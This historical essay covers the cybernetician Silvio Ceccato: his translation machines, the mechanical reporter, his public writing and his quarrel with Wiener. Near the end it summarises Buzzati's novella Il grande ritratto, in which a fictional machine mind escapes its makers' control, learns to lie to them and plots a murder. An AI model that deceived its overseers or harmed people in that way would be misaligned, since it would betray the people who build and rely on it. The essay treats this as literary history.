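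By September 1961, German had replaced Chinese among the four languages, and the vocabulary had grown quickly. Ceccato and Zonta had an input list of about 50,000 Russian forms from 2,500 dictionary headwords. The group added knowledge of the world much more slowly. In two years it had identified about 100 important types of relation, and only for a field of 500 headwords.

This was a serious obstacle. Among 500 words there are 124,750 possible pairs, any of which might have a relation that matters in translation. Among 2,500 words there are more than three million. In *A device in order to improve the quality of machine translation*, a sympathetic account, Benedetti (2005) concedes that the preparatory human work grows "exponentially" with the dictionary. The number of pairs grows more slowly than that, but five times as many words still means about 25 times as many pairs. Benedetti regards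 the problem as merely practical, but for Ceccato it had to be more than that, because he had staked his theory of the mind on translation that could keep improving.

The machine also processed each sentence separately. Von Glasersfeld and colleagues admitted in 1961 that it therefore could not always identify what a pronoun referred to, since the person meant by "she" is often named in the previous sentence. The rule for articles must have had the same problem, because it depended on whether something had already been mentioned, and the machine could check only the current sentence.

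In June 1963 Buzzati visited Ispra at Ceccato's invitation and saw a demonstration of a system that translated between Italian, Russian and German. According to the headline of his article, the machine was given the Russian word for "man" and answered in Italian, "It's the man." Buzzati was a friend of Ceccato's, and a few examples cannot show a visitor how well a system would translate ordinary text. Benedetti describes the translation research of 1959 to 1966 as almost entirely theoretical and says that it stopped before anyone could judge the results. The group probably ran parts of the method on a computer, but there is no sign that it translated ordinary documents or measured how often its translations were right.

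Even a successful program would have been weak evidence for Ceccato's theory of thought. In 1961 he and Zonta explained that no existing machine could perform all the operations behind words. Their computer processed code numbers that stood for what human analysts had already found. It could combine them in new ways, but it did not see, attend or imagine. To test the theory more directly, Ceccato needed a machine that did some of the observing itself.

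### The mechanical reporter

Soon after Adamo II, the school began to design a machine that would perceive a scene and speak about it. The plan included memories, comparators and a "consciousness gate", which would select what entered the current thought. Nobody had built the machine by 1959. In 1961 Ceccato and Zonta announced that construction of a "very limited" model would begin for Euratom before the end of the year.

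This was most likely the machine that became known as the *cronista meccanico*, or mechanical reporter. According to Lima, who draws on an article by Buzzati, it was to approach objects on a table with a mechanical arm, examine them, and describe the scene using Ceccato's mental operations. The objects were a pear, an apple, a lemon, a plate, a glass and a mechanical tortoise.

The objects were few but sensibly chosen, because the reporter would have had to describe relations and changes, such as a plate holding an apple or a tortoise walking away, as well as name things. It probably did not get that far. Buzzati's headline of 30 May 1964 announced only that the mechanical reporter was beginning to move its eyes, and Lima quotes no description that it produced.

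Ceccato forecast that in forty years the reporter would develop into a machine that could cover news needing only a factual account, much like sports reporting. Lima thinks he was "not too far off", because Reuters used AI in February 2020 to make automated video reports of a football match. She counts sixty years from the forecast to the Reuters reports, which makes it about twenty years too early. But she cites it from his 1972 book *La mente vista da un cibernetico* ("The Mind as Seen by a Cybernetician"), and if he first made it there, it was only eight years too early. He correctly predicted which kind of journalism machines would do first, but not how they would do it, since the later systems were not based on his reporter and did not use his mental operations.

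### Why the work stopped

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of experts advising the American government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American agencies then cut their funding for machine translation. Benedetti says this is why Ceccato's project ended.

In 1961 Ceccato and Zonta had already warned that researchers who merely swapped words would raise hopes too high, and that when those methods reached their limits, people would conclude that machine translation was impossible.

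But their own method was also hard to defend to a sponsor. Ceccato admitted in Venice that he could not give a completion date or a final cost. He praised the "strikingly excellent results" of a rival machine that Gilbert King had developed at IBM, and called Leon Dostert's procedure at Georgetown University useful. He accepted that such methods were at first the only practical ones for governments that wanted to read the foreign press soon. An Air Force official could have read this as a reason to fund King and Dostert.

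Ceccato's best argument was that his approach would be more useful to a different kind of sponsor, such as a ministry of education or a national research council, because studying how people translate would also help linguistics and physiology. Italy's National Research Council was already backing the Centre, so the American cuts do not fully explain why it closed. Nebbia blames the loss of American money for the end of the translation work and says that Italian academics ridiculed Ceccato, but does not date the Centre's closure.

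### University posts

Ceccato never became a full member of the academic profession. He was a *libero docente* in theoretical philosophy, so he was licensed to lecture but had no salaried chair.

He also had dealings with the Catholic University of Milan, whose founder and first rector was Agostino Gemelli, a Franciscan friar and physician. Lima says that Gemelli vouched for Ceccato when he applied for a professorship in philosophy there, and calls Gemelli his employer, but she does not say what post he held. In a memoir published in 1996, long after Gemelli's death, Ceccato wrote that Gemelli once told him in despair that he was such a good man but such a heretic. Ceccato says he answered that this was because Gemelli was a Catholic and he himself was a Christian. We have only Ceccato's version, which ends with his own reply, but it still shows that an influential academic could find his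 ideas unacceptable and help him anyway.

Nebbia says Ceccato later got a post teaching applied linguistics in Milan. This may have been at the University of Milan, where he had his Centre, or at IULM, a private university specialising in languages that opened there in 1968. He was then refused an associate professorship, and newspapers, magazines and universities gradually excluded him.

Nebbia blames the academics, who he says never forgave Ceccato's private money, worldly success, irony and indifference to official science. Nebbia knew and admired Ceccato, and he quotes nobody who voted against Ceccato. Hostility may well have played a part, but it was not universal, since the University of Milan housed the Centre and the National Research Council supported it.

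There are also more ordinary explanations. Nebbia mentions that new generations of engineers and mathematicians were taking over cybernetics, while new humanists and philosophers were taking over linguistics. Ceccato worked in both fields but didn't fit into either. An appointments committee would also have found that his largest project had ended without results it could assess, and that much of his school's work had appeared in a journal he edited. His age may also have mattered. Italy created the rank of associate professor only in 1980, so if Nebbia is using the term strictly, Ceccato was at least 66 when he was turned down.

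## How did Ceccato present cybernetics and intelligent machines to the public?

Ceccato told the Italian public that machines should take over people's dull work, but that most of the machines then called intelligent did not deserve the name. Few of his readers had probably seen a computer. Italy had four in January 1957 and 137 four years later, according to *Il percorso italiano verso l'informatizzazione*, Altronovecento's history of how Italian firms began to use computers.

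Magazines were writing about "electronic brains" before the first one arrived. People made light of their fear by saying that a machine that could reproduce even part of the human brain would be as big as St Peter's and need Niagara Falls to cool it. Somenzi, Ceccato's co-founder, published an article called "Fear of Machines" in 1953. Meanwhile, IBM was promising Italian managers "relief for the human mind".

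### Newspapers, schools and television

Ceccato held conversations with primary-school children that Nebbia calls famous. He described them in a column in the Milan daily *Il Giorno* until the paper dropped it, and the publisher Feltrinelli collected the articles in *Cibernetica per tutti* ("Cybernetics for Everyone"). Nebbia counts three volumes of it, dated 1968 to 1974. The third may be *La terza cibernetica* ("The Third Cybernetics"), which Feltrinelli published in 1974. Ceccato also wrote about teaching in *Il maestro inverosimile prime esperienze* (1973) ("The Unlikely Teacher: First Experiences").

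One subject Ceccato explained to newspaper readers, students and teachers was how the eyes zigzag over a face or a painting, looking for likenesses and differences. It suited beginners because it offers an easy way to grasp the school's claim that seeing is something a person does. There was also laboratory evidence for this claim. Parini, a painter who worked at the Milan Centre, recalls in a 2009 memoir of the Centre that the Academy of Sciences in Moscow sent it Alfred Yarbus's records of people's eye movements in front of a painting by Repin. The viewers looked at what interested them and ignored the rest.

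The first volume of *Cibernetica per tutti* also included some theory. In a passage that Parini quotes, Ceccato separates "transformative" activities from "constitutive" ones, and says that only the constitutive ones make up the mind. For Parini's group, joining or crossing two things is transformative because it changes them physically, while seeing them as orderly or disorderly is constitutive. In 1968, two years after American funding for machine translation had ended, Ceccato boldly told his readers that the road to discovering the mind was marked out and the first steps taken.

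According to Nebbia, lecture organisers and broadcasters were keen to have Ceccato until the 1970s. In June 1964 Swiss television filmed a documentary on his work, *La fabbrica della mente* ("The Factory of the Mind"), in the Milan studio of the artist Lucio Fontana. The following month the magazine *L'Europeo* ran an article with a picture of the artificial eye of Ceccato's observing machine. In 1972 the publishing arm of RAI, the Italian state broadcaster, published *La mente vista da un cibernetico*.

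His lectures could still be hard to follow. Bettoni (2025) remembers one called "Magic seen by a cybernetician", held at a Milan hotel in February 1981. Bettoni had found *La terza cibernetica* "like a revelation", but he took so many notes at the lecture that he felt he had understood little or nothing. He nearly went home without introducing himself, but he stayed and worked with Ceccato for the next 17 years.

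### The quarrel with Wiener

Ceccato used his popular books to distinguish his "cybernetics of the mind" from Wiener's "bionics". He drew the contrast in *La mente vista da un cibernetico*. Lima reports that in *La terza cibernetica* he aimed to reproduce mental operations, not mechanical tasks.

He gave his reasons in *Cybernetics as a Discipline and an Interdiscipline*, an essay that the journal *Diogenes* published in 1966. He says in it that he and Maretti built Adamo II eight years earlier, so he probably wrote it in about 1964. He also says that the Milan Centre was six years old, so it would have opened in about 1958.

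The essay lists four things that people meant by cybernetics: the study of information, of control in machines and animals, of automation, and of the higher human activities in order to reproduce them in a model. Ceccato preferred the last. He thought control and automation were at least related to it, because someone who sets a goal and corrects mistakes is using intelligence. He doubted that the study of information belonged with the others. He suspected that cyberneticians described ordinary mechanical connections as "information" because it made their machines, and especially themselves, look clever.

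His main objection was that purpose and regulation are mental categories that people apply to things rather than find in them. Legs are only parts of the body until somebody thinks of them as a means of walking, and a whistle is only a noise until somebody takes it as a signal. Likewise, a machine's balls, levers and valves become a "regulator" only when somebody, such as an engineer, thinks of them as one.

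Ceccato gave the example of a missile that misses its target and turns to try again. He pointed out that people call the missile intelligent and say that it perceives its error, but nobody says this of a boomerang, which comes back to the hunter when it misses.

The comparison is funny but not quite fair. A boomerang's path depends on its shape and the throw, so it doesn't change if the prey moves, whereas a guided missile turns when its target turns. Wiener was interested in that feedback, and the difference remains whether or not anyone is thinking about purposes. The example better supports a more modest conclusion, that correcting a course is not enough to make something intelligent.

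### Right answers and human activities

Ceccato thought machines could and should do whatever was regular and repetitive in human work, from peeling potatoes and washing dishes to mental work. He included translating and summarising because tens of thousands of books and magazines came out every year and fewer and fewer people could do the job. He hoped that machines "in increasing number" would relieve people of monotonous and degrading tasks.

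As he and Zonta had done in 1961, Ceccato objected when engineers confused a result with the activity by which people reach it. In his example, somebody writes out a list of multiplications, including 3 × 5 = 15, and builds a machine that replaces "3 × 5" with "15". The answer is right, but Ceccato denied that the machine multiplies. His proof was that it fails when given a multiplication that is not on the list. (The English translation has it fail on one that the list's author has "already multiplied", which must be a slip for "not already".) He added, "Fortunately computers are not built like that!"

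Ceccato thought that many translation projects only substituted signs. A mechanised dictionary that replaces the Italian "cane" with "dog" gives the same result as the best human translator. Its builders can add "runs" for "corre", and store "cane nero" as "black dog" to get the English word order. The output gets better, but the machine is still substituting signs, whereas a person first gets a general idea of the text's meaning and then translates. Ceccato said that his colleagues should have called their work the mechanisation of dictionaries, and asked what would then have become of their prestige.

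He made a similar complaint about machines that recognise a letter in different typefaces. He welcomed such a machine if it was reliable, fast and cheap, but he said one investigator would present it as a solution to Plato's problem of abstraction. The engineer starts with the kinds already sorted, so the machine doesn't explain how people come to recognise different things as belonging to one kind, which is what Plato wanted to know.

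### Must a machine work as people do?

Ceccato's examples do not all support the same answer. The multiplication list does not count as multiplying because it cannot handle a new case. An electronic computer can, and Ceccato seems to have accepted that it really multiplies, although its circuits do not work the way a schoolchild does. By that standard, a machine performs an activity if it can do it in general, even if it does not do it the way a human would.

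Ceccato wanted a translating machine to understand the text first, as a person does, which was more than he asked of a machine that multiplies. He could have defended the difference. Mathematicians have defined multiplication exactly, so nobody needs to ask how people do it, but a good translation depends on working out what the writer meant. Still, the obvious way to check whether a machine has worked out the meaning is to give it new and difficult sentences. Today's translation programs, which learn from enormous numbers of examples, can translate sentences that nobody has translated before, and they don't use Ceccato's correlations. They pass the test he set for multiplication. If he refused to call them translators because they do not work as people do, he would be testing for likeness to humans rather than intelligence.

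Chess is another example. Ceccato described a machine that repeats moves from famous tournaments, and wondered whether human players unknowingly do much the same. A program that searches through millions of positions can beat a grandmaster without repeating old games or thinking as a grandmaster does.

He was right to care about method for a different reason. He wanted a model of the mind, and a machine that reaches right answers differently from people does not explain how people reach them. In the week Ceccato died, l'Unità's *La macchina computa, dunque pensa* (1997) reported on a recent congress of Italian philosophers in Bari, where Giuseppe Trautteur said that we would learn nothing about consciousness or intentionality, the mind's capacity to be about something, even from machines truly similar to people. This may be true of consciousness, but if a machine built to the school's formulas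 made the same mistakes as people, that would be some evidence about how people think.

### Labels, money and danger

Ceccato warned against misleading descriptions of machines partly because they led sponsors to waste money. He mentioned Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, which reacted to light and to the state of their own batteries and were supposed to solve the problem of free will. Ross Ashby's homeostat kept itself in balance when conditions changed, and people called it a "brain". Another device strung words together by chance, and its promoters presented it as an electronic poet. In his view, such descriptions give the impression that researchers have solved problems they have not yet even put in a solvable form. Sponsors then invest heavily in projects that soon collapse, and once the surprise has worn off, the public decides that cyberneticians are superficial, amateurish and ignorant.

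The warning was sensible, but Ceccato did not avoid the problem himself. He let his own group use names taken from human activities, arguing that it had first tried hard to understand those activities, though he admitted that its analyses were "still insufficient". Newspaper readers could not have known about this distinction. In 1963 one of Buzzati's articles about him was published under a headline about the machine learning to "think" like a human being.

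There is little sign that Ceccato worried about machines doing harm. His concerns in the *Diogenes* essay are wasted money, lost credibility and confusion about human beings. He uses a missile to make a point about vocabulary and does not discuss what happens if it follows the wrong aircraft. The subtitle of *La terza cibernetica*, "For a creative and responsible mind", refers to a mind's responsibility, which need not include an engineer's responsibility for a machine. Lima, Nebbia and Parini report no warning from him about machines escaping control.

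He could also be reassuring. In its obituary, l'Unità quotes him as saying of his machine, "It translates, it speaks, it thinks, but it can never replace man." The newspaper links the remark to Adamo II, which did not translate, so he may have been talking about his plans more generally. He said "it thinks" even though he had criticised others for using such labels.

### Buzzati and *Il grande ritratto*

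The fears belong to his friend Dino Buzzati, who wrote eight articles about Ceccato's work for the *Corriere della Sera* between 1956 and 1964. He also drew on it for a science-fiction novella, *Il grande ritratto* (in English, *Larger than Life*), which a weekly magazine serialised in July and August 1959. By Lima's own list, five of the eight articles had already appeared, four of them in March and April 1959, although she says that the novella came before most of them. The earlier dates strengthen her case for Ceccato's influence, because Buzzati had just spent two months explaining Ceccato to newspaper readers.

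In the story, a scientist named Endriade builds a huge bodiless mind, Numero Uno, at a secret military site and tries to recreate his dead wife Laura in it. The technical talk comes from Ceccato. The builders refuse to teach the machine a language because they want "the actual imprint of thought itself", and Endriade credits the system of "Cecatieff", a misspelling of the name in Ceccato's 1951 title. Another scientist remarks, much as Ceccato did, that automata that react to light are commonplace.

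A colleague, Ismani, asks what will happen if the machine's thought one day escapes their control. Endriade answers that they hope it will, since a mind without freedom would not be a mind. Ismani then asks whether such an intelligent machine might deceive them, and it does learn to lie. It also longs for a body and wants to die. Its makers have given it a bomb so that it will believe it is free to kill itself, but it discovers that the bomb is not armed. It then plans to murder Ismani's wife so that Endriade will have to destroy it, and he does so before it can kill her.

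None of this comes from Ceccato's theory, which describes attention and thought but not jealousy or despair. In the *Diogenes* essay he insisted that an engineer's purpose does not become the machine's own. But he also hoped to build a machine that would perform mental categories, including purpose, and if he had succeeded, he would have had to answer Ismani's question.

The two friends joked about the subject in private. In a Christmas note of 1955, Buzzati called Ceccato a "diabolical" and extremely dangerous creature and asked if he would be flying to Rome by necromancy. In 1960 they both spoke at "Computers: intelligent machines?", a conference that IBM organised in Florence, where a Jesuit from Vatican Radio gave closing remarks. When Buzzati visited the research centre at Ispra in 1963, he was astonished to find the fence, the greenery and the silence just as he had imagined them.

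### The Rimini painters

Ceccato's influence on artists was more practical. Parini met him in Milan in 1958, and ZKM's *Gruppo di ricerca cibernetica* (2010) dates Parini's invitation to the Centre to 1959. Because Parini was a painter, Ceccato asked him to draw the essential structure of each object that the mechanical reporter was to recognise. Parini lists seven objects, including a melon and a head of lettuce. He took the problem home to Rimini and discussed it with his friends Giulio Tedioli and Giorgio Scarpa. By the spring of 1963 they had formed a group that met in an engineer's workshop. It exhibited as Gruppo V, for "vision", and as the Gruppo di ricerca cibernetica.

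To study how people see simple figures, the painters looked at a right-angled triangle in nine positions and recorded where their gaze moved and stopped. They then looked again with pairs of words in mind, such as "light" and "heavy" or "beautiful" and "ugly". Ceccato supplied the theory that in ordinary looking, a person takes one unit, relates it to the next, and moves on. In the aesthetic attitude, he said, the person holds both units and relates them at the end, which gives the whole a rhythm.

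Parini believed the Centre had confirmed this difference by experiment, but the painters were observing themselves and already knew the theory. Parini also admits that the pairs of words produced many ambiguities. The work was more successful as art and teaching. The group showed its analyses in Zagreb in 1965 and 1968, at international exhibitions of the New Tendencies movement. Parini also taught in a school, where he gave his pupils a pattern of small circles. It looked orderly or disorderly depending on the path their eyes took, so they could see that order was not simply a property of the pattern.

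### Beauty, happiness and Socrates

These studies led towards Ceccato's late books on beauty, *La fabbrica del bello* ("The Factory of Beauty", 1987) and *Mille tipi di bello* ("A Thousand Kinds of Beauty", 1995). If beauty depends on how a person attends to a thing, people can learn to find more of it. He probably came to write about happiness by similar reasoning, because in his theory people make their own experience and so can be advised on how to improve it. Nebbia says that from the 1970s Ceccato devoted himself to spreading "serenity and the smile", in popular newspapers and broadcasts and in *L'ingegneria della felicità* ("The Engineering of Happiness", 1985). Nebbia also remembers an article by Ceccato from 1994, so at least one newspaper or magazine was still publishing him then.

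In 1988 Ceccato acted in Luciano De Crescenzo's film *32 dicembre*. The old critic of philosophy played a madman who believes he is Socrates.
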